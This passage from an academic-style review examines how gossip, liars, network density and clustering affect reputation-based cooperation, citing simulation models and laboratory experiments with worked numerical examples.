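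Suppose Ann must decide whether to help Bo while Cy watches. Ann's future income depends on Cy's opinion of her, which will depend partly on what Cy thinks of Bo. If opinions are independent, Ann can't infer anything about Cy's view of Bo from her own, so she gains nothing by treating recipients she thinks are good differently from those she thinks are bad. She does best to help everybody if the approval she can expect from helping is worth more than c, and nobody if it is worth less.

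Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable in this case. At best, a norm leaves newcomers earning exactly as much as the residents, so they can spread by chance. Leimar and Hammerstein's objection to image scoring, that a self-interested donor has no reason to look at the recipient's score, then applies to every rule. Murase and Hilbe leave open one possibility, a mixture of simple standers and unconditional helpers. Earlier models suggest that such a mixture can resist open defectors, but nobody knows whether it could resist a wider range of strategies.

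Correlation gives Ann a reason to discriminate. Under stern judging, suppose she thinks Bo is good. If she helps, Cy approves when Cy also thinks Bo is good, which has probability a. If she refuses, Cy approves only when Cy thinks Bo is bad, which has probability 1 − a. Ignoring mistakes in judging, helping raises her chance of approval by 2a − 1, and approval is worth b to her. Helping a good recipient therefore pays if

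2a − 1 > c/b.

This condition has the same form as q > c/b, with agreement in place of knowledge. With b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, a must exceed two thirds. When everybody watches every encounter but judges it separately, a is 0.5 under stern judging, which therefore fails however large the benefit is. Under simple standing, a is about 0.98 when observers misjudge 2% of acts.

Watching the same events therefore helps agents agree only if their assessment rule doesn't magnify small differences. The source of information also matters. Under simple standing with a 2% error rate, Murase and Hilbe's equations show that 98% of opinions are good if everyone shares them, about 96% if everyone watches the same encounters and judges separately, and 87.5% if each encounter has a single observer.

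Murase and Hilbe's upper limit for simple standing is stricter than the one above. If everyone watches and mistakes are rare, agents who always help can spread once b/c exceeds about 2, a range that would include the running example. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis, the agents who think well of everybody sometimes misjudge people and refuse to help them, so they are weaker invaders than agents who always help.

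### How much gossip restores agreement

People who adopt one another's opinions come to agree more often. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated how much gossip cooperation requires. In their model, each agent first judges every other agent from one randomly chosen encounter. T rounds of gossip follow. In each round, every agent picks a random peer for each third party and adopts that peer's opinion of the third party. Judging and gossip alternate until reputations settle, and agents change their strategies only after that.

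In a population of N agents, T rounds of gossip multiply the number of disagreements by e^(−T/N). In a second version of the model, each agent instead consults a single shared source with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own opinion. The two versions have the same effect when Q² = 1 − e^(−T/N).

Kawakatsu and colleagues focus on stern judging, which produces the most cooperation under public assessment but fails under private assessment. Without gossip, their populations always end in open defection. With enough gossip, a population of conditional cooperators can resist both open defectors and unconditional helpers. The table gives the minimum amounts of gossip needed, calculated from their formula using the error rates in their examples, where observers misjudge 2% of acts and 2% of intended help fails.

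| b/c | Rounds of gossip among 100 agents | Disagreements that gossip must remove | Equivalent chance of consulting one shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51 | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 34 | 29% | 54% |
| 3 | 21 | 19% | 43% |
| 5 | 12 | 11% | 33% |

At b/c = 3, gossip can sustain cooperation by removing only about a fifth of the disagreements. The required reduction rises steeply when helping is barely worthwhile, and below a b/c of about 1.06 no amount of gossip is enough. Even with enough gossip, universal defection remains stable, so the population must start with enough conditional cooperators.

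Because the effect depends on T/N, a population of 1,000 needs ten times as many rounds as a population of 100. Murase and Hilbe likewise expect opinions to align less easily in larger groups, and suggest that this limits how large a group can be for indirect reciprocity to work.

Agents can also reach agreement by observing more. In 2024 Michel-Mata and colleagues modelled agents who judge others from several observations instead of one. They found that this can maintain cooperation without gossip or a central authority, as long as agents tolerate some bad acts. Suppose an honest agent's attempts to help fail 5% of the time. An observer who judges the agent by one act will wrongly condemn it 5% of the time. If the observer watches two acts and condemns the agent only when both fail, that falls to 0.25%.

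But the same tolerance protects agents that cheat only some of the time. An agent that cheats in a quarter of its dealings has a 25% chance of being condemned under the first rule, but only about a 6% chance under the second.

### When speakers lie

False gossip doesn't always harm cooperation. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that biased gossip, which misreports someone's standing, can either help or hinder it, depending on the direction and size of the bias. But the strategies that compete in their model differ only in whom agents help, so the model can't show whether honest speakers would outlast liars. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, took a gossip model that Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Martin Nowak had published in 2009 and let honest and dishonest speakers compete in it. A randomly chosen listener asks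 a randomly chosen speaker about a third agent and adopts whatever opinion the speaker reports. Speakers can follow one of four strategies:

- They can report their opinions truthfully.
- They can call everyone good, which protects cheats.
- They can call everyone bad, which slanders honest agents.
- They can reverse their opinions, calling good agents bad and bad agents good.

An agent's honesty evolves separately from its cooperation, so reliable helpers and open defectors may each be honest or dishonest.

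Számadó and colleagues tested the social norms of image scoring, shunning, simple standing and stern judging in simulated populations of 100 agents. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by between 1 and 5. At the start, 80% of agents were honest and 80% were conditional cooperators. Under image scoring and shunning, donors didn't just refuse to help bad recipients but punished them, which lowered both sides' payoffs.

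They ran 1,700 simulations for each rule. After 10,000 steps, cooperation survived in 96 runs with simple standing, 89 with shunning, 2 with image scoring and none with stern judging. When 90% of agents began as honest and 90% as conditional cooperators, the numbers for simple standing and shunning rose only to 107 and 105. Harsher punishment raised the number for shunning to 120, the highest count, but cooperation still collapsed in 93% of those runs.

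The collapse has two causes. First, lies stop agents from reaching agreement. Honest gossip usually removes random mistakes, because an opinion that few agents hold tends to die out as agents copy one another. Számadó and colleagues estimate that in a population of 100 with a 2% error rate, about 67 exchanges are enough on average to eliminate the wrong opinions about an agent.

Speakers who report the opposite of what they believe undo this process. Suppose 90% of agents correctly think Bo is good, and a fifth of all agents lie in this way. Although only 10% of agents think Bo is bad, 26% of reports about Bo are negative. Liars who think Bo is good contribute 18%, and honest agents who think Bo is bad contribute the other 8%. Honest agents who hear these reports believe them and pass them on. In the next round, about 36% of reports are negative, and the share keeps rising towards half.

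The other cause is that nothing in the model removes liars. Speakers lose nothing by lying, gain nothing by telling the truth, and don't expect to deal with the listener again. Honest speakers and liars who treat others the same way therefore earn the same, and their shares of the population drift at random. Honest speakers can take over only by luck, if liars happen to die out while still rare.

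Random drift in how agents speak about each other is enough to make reputations useless. Számadó and colleagues measure donors' ability to tell good agents from bad ones as q = 1 − 2m, where m is the chance that a reputation is wrong. Cooperation requires q > c/b, so with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, fewer than a third of reputations can be wrong. If the four speaking strategies become equally common, half of the speakers will call any given agent good, whatever they think of that agent. Reports then contain no information and q falls to zero, so cooperation fails for any positive b and c. A higher b or a more forgiving rule can delay the collapse by letting cooperation withstand more errors, but neither gives honest speakers an advantage.

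In McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers spread because they benefit from deception, until they become common enough for donors to recognise them. The liars in Számadó and colleagues' model gain nothing from lying, so their numbers have no such limit. Those who call everyone good also make open cheating more rewarding, because they conceal other agents' defections and so raise f for cheats who haven't incurred the cost d of hiding anything.

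The assumption that speakers are indifferent is extreme, but relaxing it could help or harm honesty. People who compete for partners or status have reasons to slander their rivals, and Számadó and colleagues cite research on gossip as a form of verbal aggression. But real speakers often meet their listeners again and can lose their trust. The simulations show that honest reporting needs its own explanation, because rewarding people for helping others doesn't reward them for telling the truth. They don't show that reputation must fail wherever people can lie.

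Some false reports also do more harm than others. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated 200 agents playing a game with a common pot, in which existing members of each group used reputations to choose the others. Their model included transmission errors but no deliberate lies. In groups of four, cooperators survived even when listeners misheard nearly half of the favourable reports as unfavourable. Mistaking defectors for cooperators did much more damage, because it let defectors into new groups. Errors in both directions did the most damage. If lies work the same way, falsely praising defectors does more harm than falsely criticising cooperators, at least where agents can choose their partners.

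### Can listeners screen out liars?

Számadó and colleagues describe three conditions under which selection could favour honest speakers: speakers and listeners share an interest, false signals carry a suitable cost, or listeners can check what they hear. Standard models of indirect reciprocity exclude the first two. They also make checking very difficult because they assume a large population in which any two agents meet at most once.

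In Mayuko Nakamaru and Masakado Kawata's 2004 model, the liars are defectors who spread good rumours about themselves, according to Számadó and colleagues. When agents interact many times in each turn, listeners can check these rumours against their own experience. Cooperators who behave much like tit-for-tat (help at first, then copy the partner's last move) can then resist the liars, as can agents who pass on a good rumour only if their own dealings with its subject support it. When agents interact only a few times per turn, the number of liars grows.

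Honesty survives here because listeners have plenty of direct experience with their partners and every liar is also a defector. A listener whose partner defects therefore also learns that the partner's rumour is false. Direct experience wouldn't expose Számadó and colleagues' cooperative liars, who treat their own partners well and lie about somebody else.

Motohide Seki and Nakamaru extended this line of work in 2016 to several types of false information and to listeners who assess what speakers tell them. To assess a report, listeners need other evidence, such as their own experience, reports from other speakers or the speaker's record. Each kind of evidence helps only under certain conditions.

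Comparing several reports works if most speakers are honest and form their opinions separately. If a fifth of reports are false, a listener who believes the majority of three speakers will be wrong about 10% of the time instead of 20%. The extra reports add nothing if half of all reports are false, because the majority is then wrong half the time, or if all three speakers are repeating the same rumour. Comparing reports reduces the damage from each lie, but it won't make liars less common unless listeners also refuse to help those they catch. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which the chance to ask for a second report curbed negative gossip about rivals when competition was weak, but didn't sustain cooperation.

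Relying on the speaker's record creates a further problem, because a report that a speaker lied may itself be a lie. Számadó and colleagues call this the problem of second-order honesty. Screening out distrusted speakers can also discard useful information. When Giardini and Vilone restricted gossip to agents who didn't think badly of each other, cooperation fell more quickly as groups had less freedom to choose their members, because defectors had also been passing on useful information. The defectors in that model didn't lie on purpose, so the result shows the harm screening can do but not how much it would help against deliberate liars.

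Speakers may also gain from gossip. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* presents a model in which gossipers multiply because other agents, concerned about their own reputations, cooperate with them. This removes the assumption that speakers gain nothing, but it rewards agents for gossiping, not specifically for telling the truth. Stanford University (2024) reports that cooperation thrived in this model only when the gossip was accurate. If agents fear false gossip as much as true gossip, they could cooperate with a liar as readily as with an honest gossiper.

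*Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* points out that gossipers also run a risk if the person they talk about finds out who spoke. That risk may discourage slander, but it also discourages honest people from reporting a cheat who can retaliate.

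## Does a denser network expose cheats sooner?

A network can be dense because its members deal with many partners, hear reports through many channels, or have many contacts in common. In a village the three usually go together, but elsewhere a network can have one without the others. A courier may serve hundreds of customers who never speak to each other, while the members of a small club may deal with only five people, all of whom gossip daily. Extra partners give a cheat more victims, while donors have more chances of being warned if there are more channels. Contacts in common affect whether the warning reaches somebody the cheat will deal with next.

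### How many contacts a donor needs

Suppose a donor has m contacts, and each independently passes on a true report of a recipient's defection with chance p. The donor stays ignorant only if all of them fail to pass it on, so the chance of knowing is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.1, three contacts give q = 0.27 and four give 0.34, just above the threshold of one third in the running example (b = 1.5 and c = 0.5). Each additional contact raises q by less than the one before; the fourth adds 7 percentage points, the tenth adds 4 and the fortieth adds less than 0.2. If all the contacts repeat one source, q stays at 0.1 however many there are.

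The value of extra contacts depends on how a cheat hides its defections. A seller may talk each unhappy buyer out of complaining, which works with chance f each time and lowers p to p(1 − f). Or the seller may falsify the delivery records that every buyer relies on. This fools either everybody or nobody, so donors learn the truth with chance q(1 − f). The table gives the chance that a donor hears at least one bad report when p = 0.1 and f = 0.5. The last column assumes that each contact also has a 2% chance of passing on a false accusation against an honest agent.

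| Contacts | Open defector | Cheat who hides from each contact separately | Cheat who hides from all contacts at once | Honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% | 17% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 33% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 44% | 33% |
| 40 | 99% | 87% | 49% | 55% |

Enough contacts will eventually expose a cheat who has to silence each of them separately. For a cheat who corrupts the common source, the chance of exposure can never exceed 1 − f. If f is 0.7, that ceiling is 30%, and no number of contacts gets donors to one third. (Counting the cost d of hiding would lower the threshold somewhat.)

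False accusations also accumulate as agents gain contacts. Suppose donors refuse anyone after hearing a single bad report about them, and refusing doesn't harm the donors' own reputations. Five contacts are then enough to make open defection unprofitable, and honest agents earn 0.90 each. With forty contacts, defection is still unprofitable, but honest agents earn only 0.45 because donors refuse more than half of them. Under this rule, the best number of contacts is the smallest that makes defection unprofitable.

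The formula also assumes that p stays the same as contacts are added, but it might not. In *Circles of Trust* (Lee and Persson, 2010), people share information that becomes less valuable to them as more people have it, and larger networks may share less of it. A warning about a cheat is a different kind of information, but people may still hesitate to give one if many listeners could repeat it. If p fell in inverse proportion to the number of contacts, from 0.1 with four to 0.01 with forty, q would fall from 34% to 33%, just below the threshold.

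### News that arrives in time

The classic argument for density comes from the sociologists Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie, who in 1990 compared "atomized" interactions, in which agents learn nothing about their partners' dealings with third parties, with "perfectly embedded" ones, in which they learn of them immediately. Self-interested agents could reach mutually beneficial outcomes more easily when they were embedded. The longer the news took to arrive, the stricter the conditions for such outcomes became.

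*Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust* (Raub, Frey and Buskens, 2014) sets out the reasoning in a smaller model with one seller and two buyers. In each round the buyers decide in turn whether to trust the seller, who then either delivers honestly or cheats. Another round follows with probability w. A buyer who learns of any cheating never trusts the seller again.

Suppose the seller earns 0 without a sale, 1.0 from an honest sale and 1.5 from a dishonest one, to match the donation game. If the buyers don't talk, a seller who cheats one gains 0.5 now but loses 1.0 in every later round with that buyer. Honesty then earns at least as much as cheating if w is at least one third. If each of two buyers immediately hears what happened to the other, a seller who cheats one loses both as customers, and the threshold falls to one fifth. With ten buyers who all talk, it is about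 5%.

This gain depends on the second buyer hearing the news before dealing with the seller. If the news arrives only at the end of the round, the seller can cheat both buyers in that round, gaining 1.0 instead of 0.5. The threshold then returns to one third, even though the buyers share everything they know, and the same is true with ten buyers. So extra channels deter cheating only when reports reach the next buyer before the seller does.

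Raub and colleagues also asked who would pay to connect the buyers. With these payoffs, the link matters only when w is between one fifth and one third, since below that range buyers don't trust the seller even with the link, and above it they trust the seller without it. At w = 0.25 the seller would pay up to 2.67 to let the buyers talk about its conduct, because without the link they wouldn't buy anything. Paying makes sense only if the reports are reliable, and the model assumes that all information is correct, so the seller can cheat but can't hide it or lie about it.

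King (2019), in *Whom can you trust?*, extends the idea to larger networks, where reputations spread along links to an agent's future partners. King derives a "radius of trust", the set of pairs in a community who could cooperate. People may not behave as the theory predicts. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, found no more cooperation among people who were told about everyone's dealings.

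### Contacts in common

To isolate the effect of clustering, David-Barrett (2023), in *Clustering drives cooperation on reputation networks, all else fixed*, used networks of ten agents with four contacts each. There are 59 different connected networks of this kind. All have 20 of the 45 possible links, so their density is the same, but their average clustering ranges from 0% to 70%.

In David-Barrett's model, one randomly chosen agent in a group of ten is a cheat and the rest are cooperators. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two cheats earn nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 1.5 while the cooperator loses 1.6. Everyone starts out trusting everyone else. A cooperator stops cooperating with a partner if that partner has cheated it, or if enough of its trusted contacts consider the partner a cheat. David-Barrett counted how many interactions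 agents needed, on average, before cooperators earned more than the cheat.

The number fell as clustering rose. In networks with clustering above about 30%, gossip spread so quickly that cheating became unprofitable before the cheat had met all of its contacts. Agents in this model never change their strategy, so the result shows when cheating becomes unprofitable, but not whether honest behaviour would then spread. The cheat defects openly, and the gossip is sincere.

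This is because agents deal only with their own contacts. A warning is useful only if the listener is also a contact of the cheat, so the speaker, listener and cheat must form a triangle. In the earlier example of five traders, if Cy cheats Ann, Ann can warn Bo, who can then refuse to deal with Cy. Di, whose only other contact is Ed, can hear of it only from Cy.

But a link that closes a triangle doesn't reach anyone new. An agent with four contacts, each of whom has three others, can get a warning to twelve more people in two steps if none of these contacts overlap. If the agent and its four contacts know only each other, the warning can't reach anyone else. For a fixed number of links, clustering therefore warns a cheat's present partners sooner and strangers later. This works well against a dishonest neighbour but badly against a swindler who moves to a new town after each fraud. David-Barrett's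 networks are too small to show the difference, because with ten agents nobody is far from anybody else.

Clustering may also make some lies harder to sustain. The sociologist Ronald Burt calls the gaps between groups that have little contact "structural holes". In *Network Structure of Advantage* (2012), he notes that someone who bridges such a gap can present different beliefs and identities to each side. If the two sides were in contact, they could compare what they had been told. Clustering should therefore reduce f for a deceiver who tells different people different stories, but it gives less protection against one who tells everyone the same story. The models of Raub and Weesie and of David-Barrett don't include f, so they can't test this.

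Even where clustering helps, the benefit may come slowly. *Evolutionary Reputation Games On Social Networks* describes simulations in which clustering promoted cooperation based on reputation but also made the population slower to settle.

### More partners to deal with

Without reputation, extra partners tend to make cooperation harder. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) cites a well-known rule that cooperation can evolve on a network if b/c, the benefit to the recipient divided by what the helper gives up, exceeds the number of partners each agent has. Cooperators with few partners can form clusters and mostly help each other, but they are more exposed to defectors when they have many partners. At b/c = 3, the rule allows cooperation with two partners each but not with three. Whether cooperation evolves also depends on how agents change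 their strategies, and under some procedures it fails even with two partners.

Reputation can remove this limit, depending on the assessment rule. Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, placed 400 agents on a ring and linked each to its nearest neighbours, varying the number of links from 2 to 400. The agents were unconditional helpers, open defectors or conditional cooperators. After each generation, every agent compared payoffs with a random neighbour and was more likely to copy a neighbour that had earned more. Donors acted by mistake and observers misjudged them, each 1% of the time.

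In the longest simulations, with b/c = 15, cooperation without conditional cooperators failed at every degree. With them, the results were as follows:

| Assessment rule | Everyone shares one opinion | Each agent judges privately |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | Very high cooperation at almost every degree | Full cooperation |
| Stern judging | Very high cooperation at almost every degree | Intermediate at degree 2, almost none above it |
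| Image scoring | Highest at a degree of about 64, then falls to zero | Highest at a fairly low degree, then falls |
| Shunning | Intermediate cooperation | None above degree 2 |

Under image scoring, the three strategies on a sparse network replace one another around the ring in the same kind of cycle that Nowak and Sigmund found, so cooperation always survives somewhere. Dense networks break up this pattern, and the results approach those of a well-mixed population, where image scoring fails.

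An agent's degree in this model affects only whom it deals with and whom it copies. It doesn't affect what agents know about each other, because either all agents adopt one observer's verdict or all of them watch every encounter. The simulations therefore don't test whether more links help news travel. They show that extra partners needn't undermine cooperation when everyone's record is already visible and the assessment rule tolerates disagreement. Sasaki and colleagues explicitly leave out deception, though they suggest that their results on honest mistakes might carry over to it.

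A more recent model has an optimal degree, but it applies to a type of helper that ignores reputation. In *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, Dubey and Chakraborty (2026) simulated three types of agent on random networks where every agent has the same number of links. Some agents "pay it forward", helping if the last agent they dealt with helped them. Others use image scoring, and the rest are open defectors. Each act of help gives the recipient b = 1 and takes c = 0.1 from the helper.

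In one version, the whole population is replaced each generation, and each agent keeps its own strategy or adopts a neighbour's with a probability proportional to payoff. With 150 agents, those who pay it forward were most common at a degree of 3 without reputation users and 4 with them. Agents who pay it forward can't form useful clusters with fewer links, and they meet too many defectors with more. The share of reputation users rose with degree and then levelled off, since they can recognise defectors and refuse them. Agents who pay it forward also had an optimal degree in two other versions, where only some agents are replaced at a time.

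Part of the rise in reputation users may come from how the model counts time. Each linked pair meets once per generation on average, so an agent with ten links has five times as many encounters as an agent with two. Because all scores in this version start as good in each generation, more encounters per lifetime favour reputation users, as in Nowak and Sigmund's model. This happens whether or not the network itself exposes anyone. Every change in score is also public and accurate, which gives cheats fewer options than they have in reality. In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), for example, participants in an experiment could pay to improve their visible records.

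### Gossip between friends and enemies

People don't pass every report to everyone they know. *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (Majewski and Giardini, 2024) cites a study of organisations in which gossip occurred in only 1% of the possible combinations of speaker, listener and target. If p were as low as 1%, a donor would need 41 independent contacts to reach the threshold of one third.

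Majewski and Giardini built a simulation called GODS (Gossip-Oriented Dilemma Simulator) to study how such selective gossip affects cooperation. It places 16 to 36 agents on networks of friendship and dislike recorded among real people. The agents play a trust game in which one agent sends resources to another, the amount triples, and the receiver decides whether to return some. Cooperators trust and repay partners whose reputation is good enough, while defectors generally keep what they get. Agents stay the same type for all ten rounds.

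Under local gossip, agents decide whether to pass on a report based on whether it is favourable and on who likes whom among the speaker, the listener and the target. Under perfect information, everyone sees the average of all agents' experiences with each player. Cooperators ended up richer than defectors in 43% of runs with perfect information and in 31% with local gossip. Letting reports spread without regard to friendship made little difference, so local gossip did worse mainly because news reached only part of the network.

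Local gossip made the population as a whole richer than perfect information did. Cooperators who didn't know a partner's record tended to trust them, which tripled the resources sent. On average, cooperators gained about 0.5 units and defectors about 8. Rising total wealth is therefore poor evidence that reputation is suppressing deception, because cheats can gain more than cooperators.

Majewski and Giardini also varied the number of partners in the trust game separately from the gossip network. Having more partners made cooperators worse at identifying defectors. One likely reason is that they had less direct experience with each one. In ten rounds, an agent who chooses whom to trust once per round can test each of two partners five times, but each of ten only once. Agents coped better with many partners when they could drop the worst one they had dealt with and link to the best one they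 had heard of.

Agents in GODS withhold reports but never lie. In one of its three sets of rules, defectors also cooperate at first, which lets them build a good reputation before they defect. Because this set makes cooperators more forgiving too, comparing it with the other two can't show how much defectors gain from cooperating first.

Friendship may also stop gossip from passing around the triangles that David-Barrett's result relies on. Takács and colleagues observe that people are unlikely to pass on negative gossip about someone to that person's friend. A cheat can most easily exploit its friends, so those who most need the warning may be the last to get it. Gossip can also change the ties themselves. In the model in *The effect of gossip on social networks* (Shaw, Tsvetkova and Daneshvar, 2010), two people who gossip about a third grow closer to each other and more distant from the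 third. Gossip that stayed within a triangle destroyed it, while gossip that spread through large, dense clusters strengthened them.

### When contacts repeat one another

In *Bandwidth and Echo*, Burt distinguishes two hypotheses about how closed networks affect information. The bandwidth hypothesis is that a closed network has more channels, so more information gets through. The echo hypothesis is that people disclose selectively in informal conversation, and closed networks mostly reinforce what their members already believe.

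Suppose ten friends have bought from the same seller, who cheated two of them. If people mention only the experiences that fit a listener's apparent opinion, a newcomer who likes the seller will hear up to eight good reports, and one who distrusts the seller will hear up to two bad ones. Both become more confident, and neither learns that the seller cheats one buyer in five. Adding more friends doesn't help if they are selective in the same way.

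Burt's measures of network structure also discount repetition, by counting contacts who all know each other as a single "nonredundant" source, however many there are. With p = 0.1, treating ten such contacts as one source gives q = 0.1, while ten contacts in separate circles give q = 0.65. This comparison is extreme, because friends who have each dealt with the seller have separate evidence even if they talk daily. A donor needs to know how many reports are first-hand, which can't be determined from the pattern of links alone.

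According to Takács and colleagues, shared contacts let a listener check a report with someone else who knows the person concerned, while contacts in separate groups supply independent information. Burt sees benefits as well as harm in closed networks. In *Network Structure of Advantage*, he links them to trust, reasoning that their members are more likely to detect and discuss bad behaviour, and so less likely to behave badly.

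When agents repeat each other's opinions, a deceiver benefits most by influencing the first opinion. Murase and Hilbe's condition for cooperation under private assessment requires observers to agree, and repetition produces agreement whether the original report was true or false. If a deceiver wins over the agent whose opinion the others repeat, donors throughout the circle will help the deceiver. They will also think worse of anyone who refuses, at least under rules such as simple standing and stern judging.

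### Good neighbours who neglect everyone else

Accurate reputations can fail to protect people outside the group that keeps them. In *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) divided a population into equal local groups. Each player can contribute to a local pot that benefits only their group, a global pot that benefits everyone, or neither. Each player then meets a random member of their own group and decides whether to help, knowing what that person did in the previous round.

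Schnell and Muthukrishna tested which of 15 strategies could invade which others, using simple standing for their main results. When there was only one pot, reputation worked as expected, and players who helped only those who had both contributed and helped others could keep out rare defectors. Problems arose when local and global contributions competed.

One of their examples has five local groups, and a contribution is worth 3 in total if it goes to the global pot and 2 if it goes to a local one. If everyone contributes globally, each player receives 3. If one whole group switches to its local pot, its members each receive 2 from that pot and still get 2.4 from the other four groups' contributions, for a total of 4.4. Everyone else drops to 2.4. The remaining groups have the same incentive to switch, and once they all do, each player receives only 2.

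Global cooperation can resist this only if a global contribution is worth more than a local one multiplied by the number of local groups, so the requirement rises as a society becomes more fragmented. With five groups and a local value of 2, the global value must exceed 10. A partial switch is harder because a group gets less from its local pot when only some members change, and its members may refuse to help each other.

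Nobody in this model hides anything or lies. The players who abandon the global pot have earned a good reputation among the only people who can reward or refuse them. Schnell and Muthukrishna interpret this as a model of corruption and nepotism, such as officials looking after their relatives at the public's expense. Adding links inside each group wouldn't bring players back to the global pot, because members already know one another's conduct, but more dealings between groups could, since people would then also depend on outsiders' good opinion.

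## What do people do when reputations travel over a network?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people cooperate more when they can see one another's records. Corten and colleagues found no difference between groups whose members saw everyone's dealings and groups whose members saw only their own. Gallo and Yan (2015), in *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, found that cooperation almost doubled when players saw the past actions of the whole group, not just their neighbours'. In both experiments, anonymous people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money, and the records were always true. In other experiments, players could pay to falsify their records or send misleading gossip about rivals.

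### Opposite results from accurate records

Corten and colleagues tested the Raub and Weesie model, which predicts that cooperation is easier when news of each dealing reaches everyone. They recruited 156 people, nearly all undergraduates, at two American universities and divided them into 26 groups of six. In each of 40 periods, every player met two randomly chosen members of the group and decided separately whether to cooperate with each. The payoffs amounted to a donation game with b = 40 points and c = 20.

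Cooperation was somewhat lower in the groups with full information at the first university (p = 0.28), somewhat higher at the second (p = 0.2), and almost no different with the two samples combined (p = 0.82). Full information didn't make players more cooperative at their first meeting with a partner either. An earlier test of the same model, by Anatol Rapoport and colleagues, found a difference of about 19 percentage points. Corten and colleagues calculated that a sample of five would be enough to detect an effect of that size more than 80% of the time.

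They suggest that full information may spread retaliation as well as caution. If people refuse anyone who has ever defected, a single careless defection can turn a whole group against a player. When players see only their own games, any retaliation stays between the two players involved. Full information should therefore make some groups very cooperative and others very hostile. Differences between groups were larger with full information at the second university (p = 0.05), but not clearly so at the first.

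Gallo and Yan recruited 364 people online to play a game in which they could form and drop links. Each player chose one action per round, which applied to all neighbours. When players saw only their neighbours' last five actions, about 30% cooperated. When they saw everyone's last five actions, 50% to 60% did, according to a summary by Antonioni and colleagues. Showing players who was linked to whom did not change overall cooperation. However, showing them both the links and everyone's record let the most cooperative players form a community, cut off less cooperative members and refuse to take them back. The University of Cambridge reports that each interaction inside this community was worth 23% more than one in the less cooperative community.

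The networks in which everyone's record was visible also became denser and more clustered, and this density resulted from the players' own choices. Corten and colleagues suggest that close-knit groups outside the laboratory may likewise cooperate more in part because cooperative people keep their ties.

In *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015) varied how many of each other's past actions players could see. They placed 243 people in groups of 17 to 25, with each person initially linked to four neighbours on a ring. After every round, players could break any link and propose up to five new ones. Depending on the condition, they saw everyone's last five actions, last three, last one or none. Players who saw none knew how many of their neighbours had cooperated, but not which ones.

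Cooperation fell from about 50% to 20% when players had no record of one another's past actions. It stayed between 50% and 60% when they could see three or five past actions. Longer records also made links between cooperators last longer. Players judged one another mainly by the average of their past actions and by the most recent one.

### Does the freedom to drop partners explain the difference?

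Players could leave a partner who cheated them in Gallo and Yan's experiment and in Cuesta and colleagues', but not in Corten and colleagues'. Leaving is especially useful when a player has to choose one action for all neighbours at once. The player then can't stop cooperating with a cheat without also doing so with every cooperative neighbour, but cutting a link affects only the cheat. Cooperation declined in earlier experiments that used the same payoffs as Cuesta and colleagues but kept the network fixed.

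Freedom to leave isn't enough by itself, though, because cooperation also collapsed among players who could change partners but saw no records. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, 2018) seemed to show otherwise. In its experiment with 2,675 participants, cooperating meant paying 50 units to give a partner 100. When players could cut and add links every round, nearly everyone cooperated within two or three rounds, whether or not they could see the records of potential new partners.

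In a reply, *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) pointed out that even the players "without reputation" saw each current partner's last action, both before choosing their own action and before deciding which link to cut. That one action is enough to identify who has just cheated, and players who expect others to cut links with defectors have a reason to cooperate. The objection seems right, though it doesn't explain why records of potential partners added nothing in this experiment but nearly doubled cooperation in Gallo and Yan's.

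Melamed and colleagues also found that people on fixed networks could cooperate as much as people on changing ones. Northwestern University's summary of the experiment, *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, attributes this to a condition in which players chose a separate action for each partner. These players can refuse to cooperate with a cheat without hurting anyone else, so they have less need to cut ties.

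Corten and colleagues' players could do this too, in both kinds of group. Over 40 periods, each pair met about 16 times on average, so players soon learned from their own games whom to refuse and had little more to learn from other people's experiences. Records of strangers are more useful to someone choosing a new partner. In an experiment by T. K. Ahn and colleagues, where players chose separately for each partner and could sometimes pick their partners, reputation did raise cooperation.

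The freedom to change partners therefore probably explains only part of the disagreement. Rapoport and colleagues tested the same model as Corten and colleagues and found a benefit from reputation, although they reported no significance tests. Players in Rapoport's experiment had one game per round instead of two and knew less about why a partner had defected. Players in Corten's experiment could tell retaliation from an unprovoked defection, and may have punished both less.

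The effect of changing partners may also depend on how prosocial the players are. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* compared people with prosocial and egoistic leanings over 12 rounds. Being able to change partners clearly raised cooperation among prosocial players. In groups made up only of egoists, the estimated effect was about two thirds as large and not statistically significant. If that difference is real, the threat of losing partners has less influence on the people most likely to cheat.

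### When a defection might be an accident

*Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which players' records were unreliable but nobody could lie. It involved 384 students in Singapore, split into 32 groups of 12. Within each group, everyone was linked to everyone else at the start, and players saw their neighbours' last five actions. In half of the groups, each intended action had a 15% chance of turning into its opposite, and others saw only the result. The groups also differed in how often players could change their links. In each round, 6 of the 66 possible pairs could do so in slow groups, and 33 in fast groups.

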